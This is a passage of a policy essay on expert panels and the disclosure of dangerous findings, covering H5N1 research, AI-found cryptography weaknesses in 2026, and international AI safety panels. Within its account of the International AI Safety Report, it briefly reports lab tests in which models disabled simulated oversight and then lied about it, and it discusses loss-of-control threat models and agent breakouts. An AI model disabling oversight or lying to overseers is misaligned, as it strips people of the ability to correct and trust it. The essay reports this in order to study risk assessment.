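Unlike the saucer panels, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) had dangerous knowledge to protect in 2011. The board advises the US government on biological research that others could misuse. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but hardly ever spread from person to person. *Science* was considering Fouchier's paper for publication, and *Nature* was considering Kawaoka's.

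In December 2011 the government announced the board's unanimous advice that the journals should publish the general conclusions but omit details that would let someone repeat the work. The members thought a pandemic would be so harmful that even a small chance of enabling one outweighed the benefits of full publication. The advice wasn't binding, but the journals held the papers back, and in January 2012 leading flu researchers paused such experiments.

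Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and the press had reported them in frightening terms, so the public had a vivid summary but no data. The World Health Organization held a small meeting in February 2012, where most participants favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions. Members said that the revised papers did not seem to enable immediate misuse, and that the researchers had explained that ferrets infected through the air with Fouchier's virus did not die, which many people had not understood. They also cited new evidence suggesting that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in the wild.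 Finally, they said that export controls and freedom-of-information law had left officials with no workable way to send the details only to scientists who needed them.

A leak then damaged confidence in the reversal. Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted with the minority, complained in a letter to the government that officials had arranged the agenda and speakers to produce that outcome. The letter reached the press in April. The National Institutes of Health, which ran the board and had helped fund the research, denied this. Its denial would have been more credible if a body that had not funded the research had chosen the speakers.

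*Nature* published its paper in May and *Science* published the other in June. No one is known to have misused either paper since, but that proves little about a risk the board considered unlikely from the start. The dissenters may have been right about the danger, but the majority's practical point was harder to answer, because the board's original advice relied on a restricted-sharing system that nobody had built. The misunderstanding about the ferrets also shows that withholding a paper can cause more alarm than publishing it if people have already heard the frightening part.

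### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, the White House said that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This repeated an assessment from the day before, which the NSA's website shows was issued jointly by the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The three bodies had reached it "in consultation with" the technology companies. According to CNA, company representatives then joined the task force in reiterating it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had made the discoveries, therefore took part in judging how serious they were.

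Much of the encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse. In RSA, a very common method, a computer multiplies two large prime numbers, and an attacker who could recover them from the product could read the messages. A powerful enough quantum computer could do this, though the machines known to the public are far too small. The US standards agency, NIST, has therefore adopted replacements called post-quantum cryptography. Two of the main ones rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

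On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices. An unreleased Claude model had found a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. To illustrate with invented formulas, suppose the old method takes 2^(n/4) steps for a problem of size n and the new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 512, the old method takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one takes 2⁷²⁹, so the new one is far slower. At n = 16,384, the old method takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps and the new one takes 2²⁷⁴⁴, so the new one is far faster, although no computer could finish either.

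Outsiders could check this result. Anthropic had sent drafts to the government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 cryptographers who advise on how to disclose breaks in encryption and deal with the consequences. The group judged that the attack "falls far short" of compromising the current standards, according to its statement, quoted by thezvi in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum methods, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and building systems whose encryption is easy to replace. One member, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell, said running the algorithm would take unrealistic computing resources, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Another, Daniele Micciancio, pointed out that companies that stopped migrating would still be using methods such as RSA, which a quantum computer could break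 much more easily.

OpenAI and Anthropic had found other weaknesses that they did not publish, although many people assumed the lattice papers covered everything. On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these promptly to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They wrote that the post-quantum standards were unaffected and that there was no immediate threat to the public.

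#### What people could and couldn't check

The agencies' joint statement gave no probability, timeframe or reasoning. It didn't name a system, so cryptographers had nothing to test. The wording was also ambiguous, because a threat that isn't "immediate and widespread" could still be immediate but narrow, or widespread but some years away, and those call for very different precautions. The companies' later statement that the threat wasn't immediate removed some of the ambiguity.

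On the same day as the joint statement, the NSA separately called the threat "significant". Reuters could not reconcile the two statements, according to The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026). The fuller quotation in Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* helps a little, because it shows that the NSA was describing the discoveries "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing". The NSA may have meant a serious danger over several years, which would be consistent with no emergency this month.

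A danger several years off can still require action now, because spies can store encrypted messages and read them later. The mathematician Michele Mosca put this as a simple test. If x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long the migration takes and z is how long until attackers can break the encryption, there is a problem whenever

x + y > z

Britain's cyber agency wants organisations to complete their early migration by January 2031, about four years away. For a medical record that must stay private for twenty years, x + y = 24, so "not immediate" is reassuring only if the attack is more than 24 years off. For a password that changes every month, the attack only has to be just over four years off.

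Officials' guidance also revealed more than their statement did. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes NSA guidance that tells operators of sensitive government systems to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies use widely. The guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a temporary measure for systems that can't yet be upgraded. It doesn't say that anyone has broken the unapproved methods, which were unapproved anyway, but an attacker would naturally start with them. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a common elliptic-curve method. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was vulnerable. Officials will find it hard to advise people on defending a system without revealing which system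 is in danger, so they can realistically keep only the method of attack secret.

#### Rumours and responses

Rumours started well before the agencies spoke. On 25 November Scott Aaronson, a prominent computer scientist, wrote that the AI companies were almost certainly sitting on cryptographic "bombshells". Much of the talk concerned a fast way to factor large numbers, but Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026) noted that there was still no published evidence of one. On 29 November an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the new review group and had to explain that he wasn't hinting at anything. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reported that the post had 1.9 million views by midday.

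The same day, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's lattice work, posted a hash of the main paper's title, a scrambled code computed from the text. Others had recovered the title by the next morning. Leaks like this are likely once many people know a secret. If 200 people know something and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it each month, the chance that at least one does so in a month is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

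The official announcements didn't calm things down. When a trusted source gives a vague warning, readers guess at the rest, and some of them can make money by guessing well. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, was surprised by the NSA's warning and called it "quite rare". Late that evening eight companies jointly urged organisations to migrate as soon as possible, and Prince wrote, "Yes, it's a big deal. No, we can't give you all the details yet." Bitcoin fell to a two-year low the next day, while shares in two large cybersecurity companies rose more than 13 per cent. Tangermann's (2026) headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, went further than the NSA had.

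Some mathematicians blamed the secrecy. Elliot Glazer wrote that those who had kept the lattice result quiet for weeks had caused "unnecessary panic". As thezvi replied, critics were wrong to infer from a harmless paper that the companies had nothing worse, but that was hard for outsiders to know. Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, had warned on 20 November that uncertainty about AI's performance against common encryption "does real damage" because it could push people away from sound schemes (quoted in Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*). He wanted companies to publish failed attacks too. A scheme that has survived a thousand hours of attack by a strong model deserves more confidence than one nobody has tried to break.

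The British government did better with the same facts. It said there was no imminent risk to everyday encryption, that nobody had stolen any data, and that people should keep their devices up to date. Its cyber agency added that about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. Cryptographers could not check the assessment from this, but ordinary people could tell how worried to be and what to do.

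Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery more openly. In June 2026 it told the designers of HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, that its model had found a better attack. According to Anthropic's July account, it then published the full result and notified NIST's public mailing list at the same time. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. This was close to ideal, but the case was easy because HAWK was only a candidate standard and hardly anyone depended on it, while banks and power companies can't withdraw their encryption that quickly.

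Withholding the method of attack in December therefore looks justified, at least until the most exposed systems have changed. It is harder to defend keeping the reasoning secret and leaving out independent reviewers. The review group was already reading Anthropic's lattice drafts in confidence, so officials could have asked three of its members to examine the undisclosed weaknesses on the same terms and say publicly whether they agreed with the assessment. That would have revealed nothing useful to an attacker, and the public wouldn't have had to rely on the companies and agencies to judge their own handling of the discoveries.

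### What to publish, and when

A panel can separate its verdict from its evidence and give each part its own release date.

| When | What the panel should publish |
|---|---|
| At once | Its question, its members and their interests, and who supplied the evidence |
| At once | The verdict, with a period, a range of probabilities and a level of confidence |
| At once | Dissents, with any reasons that don't reveal a method |
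| At once | What people should do, and the date or event that will trigger the next release |
| Later | Methods of attack and detailed test results, once defenders have had time to act |
| Later | Verbatim records of the discussion, perhaps after five years |
| Not until a later review finds it harmless | Laboratory steps for making a pathogen more dangerous, attacks on systems that nobody can fix, and the identities of secret sources |

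Under this scheme, the agencies in December might have written: "We estimate, with moderate confidence, a 1 to 5 per cent chance that anyone will be able to read ordinary web traffic by these means before 2028. Two of three outside reviewers agree, and the third estimates 10 per cent. We will publish the mathematics by June 2028 or explain in writing why we can't." The numbers are invented, but a bank could use such a statement to plan, and everyone could judge it afterwards.

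Officials also have to decide how much evidence to include in the public version. In April 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI circulated a full report on the security of AI data centres inside the White House and released a redacted version to the public, according to TIME's *Exclusive Report*. The public version said that a $20,000 attack could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months or more, without explaining how. Owners learned enough from this to ask for an inspection, but attackers also learned that a search would be worthwhile, which is Bostrom's attention hazard, though they probably could have guessed as much. Publishing this much seems reasonable for buildings, because their owners can improve them. It would be a mistake for a pathogen, where a hint might save a capable attacker years and no defender could be ready in time.

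The best reason to withhold part of an assessment is the risk of starting a race. A panel could publish its estimate of the harm AI might do to the public but keep private its estimate of the military advantage a country would gain by being first. Rivals would still draw conclusions, but they wouldn't have an official figure to cite when asking their own treasuries for money.

A panel should always publish its advice on how to influence public opinion. The Robertson Panel's recommendation to debunk saucer stories contained nothing that would have helped the Soviet Union, and most readers in 1953 might have found it sensible. It became damaging because the government hid it. If a panel on AI thinks the public is too frightened, or not frightened enough, it can say so in its report and give its reasons.

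## International and multi-stakeholder panels that publish

A panel that uses only published evidence has little to withhold, so it can release its whole assessment at once. The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel on AI both work this way. The European Union's scientific panel publishes much of its advice, but it can also warn regulators about a particular model without announcing it. All three draw members from many countries, which makes their findings easier for governments to share but also keeps them from seeing much of the information a national panel needs.

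### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and the harm it could cause. The British government commissioned the work, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, run the secretariat, and Yoshua Bengio is the chair.

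Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how they produced the second edition, published in February 2026. More than 30 people wrote the chapters, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went to the government-nominated advisers, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers decided which comments to accept, so no government or company could veto any of the text.

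The nominated advisers gave only technical feedback. Australia's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names its adviser as Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency. China also nominated an adviser. American companies produce most of the technology being assessed, but the United States isn't among the 29 countries listed and its government had no formal part in the report. American academics did help write and review it.

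Where experts disagree, the writers describe the competing views. On loss of control, they report that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They trace the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it. This helps a minister see what evidence might settle it. But the writers don't say how many experts hold each view, so readers can't tell whether "some" means a twentieth of them or half.

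The February edition found growing evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws organisers had planted in real software. An AI company reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an intrusion. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out alone from start to finish. They also couldn't tell how much of the recent rise in attacks came from AI and how much from better detection.

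The level of danger was similarly hard to judge from the biological evidence. One OpenAI model outperformed 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. A study of the best AI tools for biological design rated 23 per cent of them as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source. But an attacker would still need equipment, materials and laboratory skill, and researchers could break security laws or weapons treaties by trying to measure how much AI helps with them.

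The report counts an incident as loss of control only if regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, so an agent that misbehaves until somebody switches it off doesn't qualify. Loss of control would require the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment that provides the opportunity. The formula for a hostile actor is similar, with intent in place of propensity, so a national panel could use much the same framework for both. In laboratory tests, models that researchers told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. The report judged that current systems could not combine such abilities reliably enough, or for long enough, to escape control in the real world.

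The International AI Safety Report 2026 used evidence from before December 2025, and the agent breakouts of 2026 soon made some of it out of date. The breakouts included the first real attack that AI carried out alone, but people stopped the agents, so the strict definition of loss of control wasn't met. Bengio's team had published two shorter updates between the full editions, in October and November 2025. It is unclear whether the team has published any more since February.

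### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms the following February. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States still has two members, as do China and Germany, and 34 other countries have one each. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair the panel.

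The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, which means they don't speak for an employer but may still have one. They come from government and the private sector as well as universities, as Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington notes. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* therefore goes too far in describing them as independent of any government, institution or company.

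UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory, and the panel's founding resolution limits it to non-military uses of AI. The panel interprets this limit as also excluding chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military. It can therefore study a criminal who uses AI to make a pathogen, but not an army that does the same. A national group that relied only on this panel would miss much of the threat from hostile states.

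The panel's main product so far is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It appeared on 1 July, 139 days after the members' terms began and just before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven subjects, which range from the science of AI to security, the economy and child safety. The report represents a "broad consensus". Members are not expected to endorse every point, but the report doesn't record who objected to what. A fuller report is due in 2027.

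The members found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and they found growing evidence that agents sometimes already violate them. They could not say how much AI raises the risk that terrorists or criminals will cause a pandemic. They also concluded that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A public report may be the only competent assessment available to those countries.

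The UN panel and the Safety Report largely agree about the dangers, but a national group shouldn't count them as two independent opinions. Bengio leads both, the UN report repeatedly cites the Safety Report, and at least two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report.

The UN panel also plans shorter briefs on pressing issues, which could make up for the long wait between annual reports. The subjects it listed in July included the environment, child safety and financial markets, but not cyberattacks or loss of control. It is unclear whether any of these briefs has come out.

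### The EU panel and its alerts

The EU's scientific panel is much closer to enforcement. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 experts on 1 June for two-year terms.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. During their terms, experts can't be employees of an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission publishes their declarations of interest. It normally has to choose one to three people from each of 30 countries (the EU's members plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

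Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, criticised this national quota in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* before the Commission made its choice. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced models, and wanted more people who had tested such models from outside the companies that build them. His worry is reasonable, but one guaranteed seat for each of 30 countries takes up at most half the panel, and the Commission could leave a country out if no suitable person applied.

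The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular general-purpose model. It works like this:

1. Members decide to prepare an alert, which they can do on their own initiative. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, they must suspect that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU or that it belongs in the AI Act's stricter category for models with "systemic risk".
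2. They gather evidence. If they need a company's documents, the member in charge must get the support of a third of the panel, or 20 people, and then ask the AI Office. The Office has two weeks to decide and can refuse, with reasons.
3. The panel votes. An alert needs a majority of all members, so 31 of the 60.
4. The panel sends the alert through a secure channel. *Article 90* requires it to identify the company's point of contact and explain the facts and the reasons for the warning.
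5. The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert. The period starts only when the alert is complete, and the Office can delay it by asking for more information.
6. The Office either closes the alert or, after informing a board of member states' representatives, uses its powers. It can demand documents, evaluate the model, or have the Commission ask the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model.

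Nobody seems to have reported that the panel has sent an alert. The AI Office's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, and on 29 August it sent companies its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* doesn't mention an alert. This is weak evidence that none has been sent, because the rules don't list alerts among the documents the Commission must publish. The rules also don't require the Office to explain publicly why it closed an alert.

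Keeping an alert confidential protects a company from a false alarm and avoids pointing attackers to a vulnerable model. But the Office could then dismiss a warning from 31 experts without anyone outside knowing. The Commission could publish the number of alerts it received and closed each year without revealing which models they concerned.

### What these bodies can't do

None of these bodies is guaranteed access to classified intelligence. Bengio and colleagues point out that data on biological and chemical risks are often secret, especially data on what states are doing with AI. The EU's experts must follow rules for handling EU classified information, so they may see some of it, but their regulation does not entitle them to intelligence that member states collect.

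These panels also can't judge how exposed one country is. The same model is more dangerous to a country whose hospitals run old software than to one whose hospitals have updated theirs, and a panel writing for thirty or more governments can't check each country's hospitals.

These panels also cannot answer within days. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed it. The public release followed on 9 July. The UN panel had published its report eight days earlier, and its next full report is due in 2027. Even an urgent EU alert could take two weeks after the vote.

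An annual report on AI also becomes outdated quickly. The United Nations report cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length after a year is between 3.3 and 8 times what it was at the start.

These limits matter less if a national group starts from the public reports and spends its own time on secret and local questions. The panel of twelve proposed earlier would have about 400 working days in total. If reviewing the published research took 160 of them, but checking and updating an existing review took only 40, the panel would gain 120 days to study intelligence and the weak points in its own country's networks. The figures are invented, but the time saved would probably be large, since more than 100 experts contributed to the Safety Report.

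But if many governments start from the same report, they will all inherit its mistakes, so each national group should recheck the few facts its answer depends on most. A government also has to be willing to use the report. The American government has kept its distance from both global bodies, although the Super Intelligence Force can still read what they publish.

### One finding in two parts

The following example of how the work could be divided is invented. A public panel reviews published tests in which a model anyone can download took control of the pumps at a simulated water plant in 12 of 40 attempts. When the testers separated the plant's office computers from its control system, the model succeeded in only 2 of 40. The panel publishes both results without describing the method of attack. It adds that no human defenders took part and that some researchers think the simulation was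 too easy.

A national group in a country with 1,200 water plants then adds what the public panel couldn't know. A survey finds that 240 of the plants, or a fifth, have not separated their networks. Intelligence agencies expect attackers to use the model against about 50 plants in the next year. If the attackers choose plants at random, the expected number of successful attacks is

50 × (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 5

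Then an agency intercepts a message showing that the attackers have a list of the plants with unseparated networks. If they attack only those, the expected number is

50 × 0.30 = 15

Intelligence has tripled the estimate, though the public finding has not changed. Local conditions affect the estimate about as much. In a neighbouring country where 90 per cent of plants have unseparated networks, about 14 of 50 random attacks would succeed.

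The national group would keep the intercept and the survey's list of plants secret, warn the 240 plants directly, and publicly advise every water company to separate its networks. If a better model came out, a national testing institute could repeat the simulation, and the group could put the new success rate into the same formula that day. It could send the result to the public panel once publication was safe.

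The public evidence would still be a weak point. Because it covers only 40 attempts, the true success rate against an unseparated plant could be from about 17 to 47 per cent, which would mean between 8 and 23 successful attacks. The national group might do better to pay for another 200 simulated attempts than to collect more intelligence.

### The comparison with climate science

Phillips (2026), in *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI*, compares the UN panel to the IPCC, which has reviewed climate research for the world's governments since 1988. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, informed the negotiations that led to the UN climate treaty two years later. This is good evidence that scientists from rival countries can agree on an account of a disputed subject, and that governments will use it in negotiations. It doesn't show that governments will do enough about the problem.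 Global emissions kept rising for decades after 1990, and Phillips raises the same doubt about AI.

The IPCC's experience also can't show that its approach suits a subject that changes as fast as AI. A full climate assessment takes five to seven years, which is tolerable because the physics stays the same. Climate scientists in many countries can take their own measurements, whereas much of the best evidence about frontier models belongs to a few companies. A criminal may also learn something from a report on which cyberattacks work, a risk that better estimates of sea-level rise don't pose.

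The two AI reports also lack one of the IPCC's most important features, line-by-line government approval of report summaries. That process is slow and can weaken the wording, but it makes it hard for governments to disown the text later. The Safety Report's writers and the UN panel's members had the final say over their own reports. This probably made both reports quicker to produce and franker, but it also means no government has committed itself to their contents.

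## How a finding leads to action, or does not

A panel's report changes nothing until someone with authority acts on it. That usually requires five things: a named person to receive the report, a duty to answer it, money, an agency to do the work, and a date for checking that the work was done. If a recommendation has an 80 per cent chance of getting each of these, and the chances are independent, it will get all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

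### Where recommendations get lost

When a report is addressed to "the government", no particular person is responsible for acting on it, so nobody is at fault for ignoring it. A named recipient can also fail to act, as Lyman Briggs did when he locked the MAUD papers in his safe.

A duty to respond makes a finding harder to ignore. When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must say in writing within 90 days whether the department will carry it out and, if not, why. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can close an alert from its experts without a public explanation. A written reply doesn't guarantee action, though, because an agency can agree "in principle" and never set a date.

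Recommendations go unfunded mostly because of timing. Agencies plan their budgets more than a year ahead, so a recommendation without a cost estimate tends to miss the next budget, and its supporters may have left by the one after that. A recommendation also needs an agency that wants to carry it out. If two agencies share the task, each can wait for the other to act. If the only suitable agency opposes the recommendation, it can do the work very slowly.

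The date for review matters because governments also reverse measures they have carried out, and a group that disbands after publishing would not notice. Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018 to plan the defence of American networks, and a successor project still tracks its 82 original recommendations. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) found that the government had fully implemented about 35 per cent of them, down from 48 per cent a year earlier. If both figures cover the same 82, about ten recommendations once counted as fully implemented no longer were.

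Such counts depend on their categories. Another 34 per cent were "nearing implementation", which FDD (2025), the think tank that houses the project, defines as partly in force or included in a bill or order with a clear path to approval. Combining the two categories would give a more impressive figure of 69 per cent.

### The Killian panel

In early 1954 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, warned in a study that a Soviet surprise attack might destroy 85 per cent of America's long-range bombers. Trevor Gardner, an Air Force official, complained to the government's Science Advisory Committee that it was neglecting the problem. The committee's members went to President Eisenhower, who was already worried about a new Soviet bomber and asked for their advice. In July he authorised James Killian, the president of MIT, to lead a panel on surprise attack.

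Killian recruited 42 scientists and engineers and divided most of them among three projects, on offence, defence and intelligence. They held 307 meetings in 20 weeks, according to a declassified CIA history (1992). MIT AeroAstro describes their access to defence plans and programmes as unrestricted.

The panel made its most famous proposal before it issued its report. Edwin Land, the inventor of the instant camera, led the intelligence project with only five other members because he preferred small committees. They took up a design by the aircraft company Lockheed for a very light plane that could photograph the Soviet Union from 70,000 feet. The Air Force had already rejected it, and Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, didn't want it either because he thought his agency's business was human spies.

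Land and Killian bypassed Dulles and went to Eisenhower in early November 1954. He asked many hard questions, then approved the plane on condition that it be kept out of the Pentagon's bureaucracy and the rivalries between the armed services. The panel offered Dulles a complete plan to build and deploy it in 20 months for $22 million. The Air Force promised engines, but nobody at the meeting to arrange the work offered to pay for the airframes, so the CIA used a reserve fund for covert activities. The plane, later called the U-2, first flew in August 1955.

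Another group of scientists had backed the same design that autumn, and one of them, James Baker, also sat on Land's committee. That group reported to the Air Force, which was committed to other planes and did not act on the advice. Since the two groups also made much of the same argument, this is unusually good evidence that the outcome depended on who received the advice.

The U-2's photographs showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer bombers than the Air Force had feared. But Land's committee had told Dulles that the plane had a good chance of avoiding detection, and Soviet radar tracked it from its first flight over the country in 1956. In 1960 a Soviet missile brought one down, which wrecked a summit meeting. Few people could have questioned the committee's estimate, because few knew of the plane.

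The government handled the rest of the panel's advice more routinely. On 17 March 1955 the panel's members briefed Eisenhower and the National Security Council (NSC), where the president meets his senior security officials. According to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 241st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), the Council then divided the 12 general and 61 specific recommendations among ten named departments and committees. It asked for a reply to each recommendation, with a rough cost, by about 15 May. The Office of the Historian's *Central Intelligence Agency Comments on the Report of the Technological Capabilities Panel* includes a written answer even to a recommendation that the CIA find better ways to detect hoaxes in its intelligence.

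The Council sorted the replies on 4 August. The declassified part of the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) shows agencies completely refusing only one of the 73 recommendations, a review of how the United States and Canada shared continental defence. They also refused parts of five others. For example, the panel had wanted the government to reconsider the three-mile limit on territorial waters, but Eisenhower thought the limit helped whichever side had the stronger navy. The Council postponed several more, including an early start on parts of a radar line across the Arctic. It accepted most of the rest, among them a small satellite, better radar coverage and research on civil defence.

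After the panel's recommendations were accepted in August 1955, officials argued about how to check whether anyone had carried them out. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson complained of "too many reports and not enough people working." Arthur Flemming, whose office had sponsored the panel, didn't want the study to be ignored. Eisenhower mostly sided with Wilson, because he thought overloaded staff would gloss over problems. He settled for one status report the following summer and left anything earlier largely to the agencies. But he wanted to know that somebody had fixed the problem of jammed communications.

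The panel had also asked the Council to give the intercontinental ballistic missile "highest priority". Bowie (1955), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Policy Planning Staff (Bowie)*, told the Secretary of State's deputy that the missile already had that rating at the Pentagon, but so did about 180 other projects. Bowie thought that cutting through clearance procedures could save a year or more. So on 13 September Eisenhower approved a stronger formula, "highest priority above all others", and required a briefing at least once a year that covered how to finish sooner. By December a shorter-range missile, which the panel had said could be ready first, shared the top rating. In January 1958 the top-priority list had seven entries, according to the CIA's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) and Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile (IRBM) Programs* (1960). The label was losing its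 value again, but the reviews continued. Cutler (1958) noted in *Briefing Note for the 353d NSC Meeting by Cutler* that the Pentagon was by then also reporting on the missiles every month.

A modern panel couldn't copy all of this. Eisenhower had asked the question himself, feared the answer and had money to spend, and much of the advice was to build things that parts of the government already wanted. The panel also contributed to an arms race, though Eisenhower told the August meeting that he wanted a few missiles as a deterrent, not a thousand. But naming an agency to respond and requiring a reply in two months and a cost estimate would work for advice of any kind.

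### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence authorisation act of August 2018. Its mandate, quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018), was to review AI technologies so as to "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States." Eric Schmidt chaired the 15 commissioners, who included senior executives from Amazon, Oracle, Microsoft and Google.

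The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) sent recommendations every quarter instead of saving them for a final report, and many were ready to use. Its *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) contains 66 recommendations, about twenty pages of draft legislative language and a chart of the funding required. One recommendation is that Congress set aside $5 million of the Army's operating money in fiscal year 2022, and $6 million each year after that, to train staff in AI. A congressional aide who supported the idea didn't have to work out which budget would fund it or how to word it.

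Draft text was especially useful because Congress passes a defence bill every year but few other laws on AI. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, writes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through that bill. After its final report in March 2021, the commission worked for another six months to get its proposals adopted. Its executive director told Defense Daily that it would start with "low-hanging fruit".

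Congress put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the defence act for fiscal year 2021, according to Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, in The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*. Nobody seems to have checked that count independently. Rigler also credited the commission with a new cyberspace bureau at the State Department, but the Solarium Commission had recommended such a bureau too. The adopted measures she described were fairly uncontroversial, such as testing recruits' computational thinking and teaching personnel officers to hire AI specialists. A bigger idea, a technology council led from the White House, doesn't seem to have made progress.

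The commission saw the threat mainly as other countries' use of AI and the danger of falling behind them. The letter that opens the 2020 report says that the winners of the AI competition "will be positioned to win a much larger game" and then lists eight main ideas. The first is defending democracies against AI-made disinformation and other hostile uses. The rest concern research, talent, chips, related technologies and alliances. None is about an AI system escaping its operators' control or an ordinary criminal using a powerful public model. An annex covers responsible development, but as a condition for using AI well. This focus fits the commission's mandate, which the executive director's letter in NSCAI's *Final Report* sums up as maintaining the American advantage in AI.

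The commission's record is therefore good evidence for attaching draft legislation to a report. It is much weaker evidence of how Congress would treat a panel that asked companies to slow down, because legislators like to fund training and would face far more opposition to a rule that delayed a product.

Both the Super Intelligence Force and the Pentagon's AI futures committee should finish in early 2027, a few months before Congress usually starts to write the next defence bill. The committee must report to the members of Congress who write that bill, while the Force reports to the president. The published parts of the Force's mandate do not require a reply, cost estimates or a later review.

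### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board lost its members in the middle of an inquiry. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the following February to investigate serious cyber incidents, roughly as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. Its members were federal officials and private security experts, and it couldn't force anyone to give evidence.

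The Cyber Safety Review Board was influential. In April 2024 it published its findings on how a Chinese group had read the email of senior American officials through Microsoft's systems. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Two months later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report.

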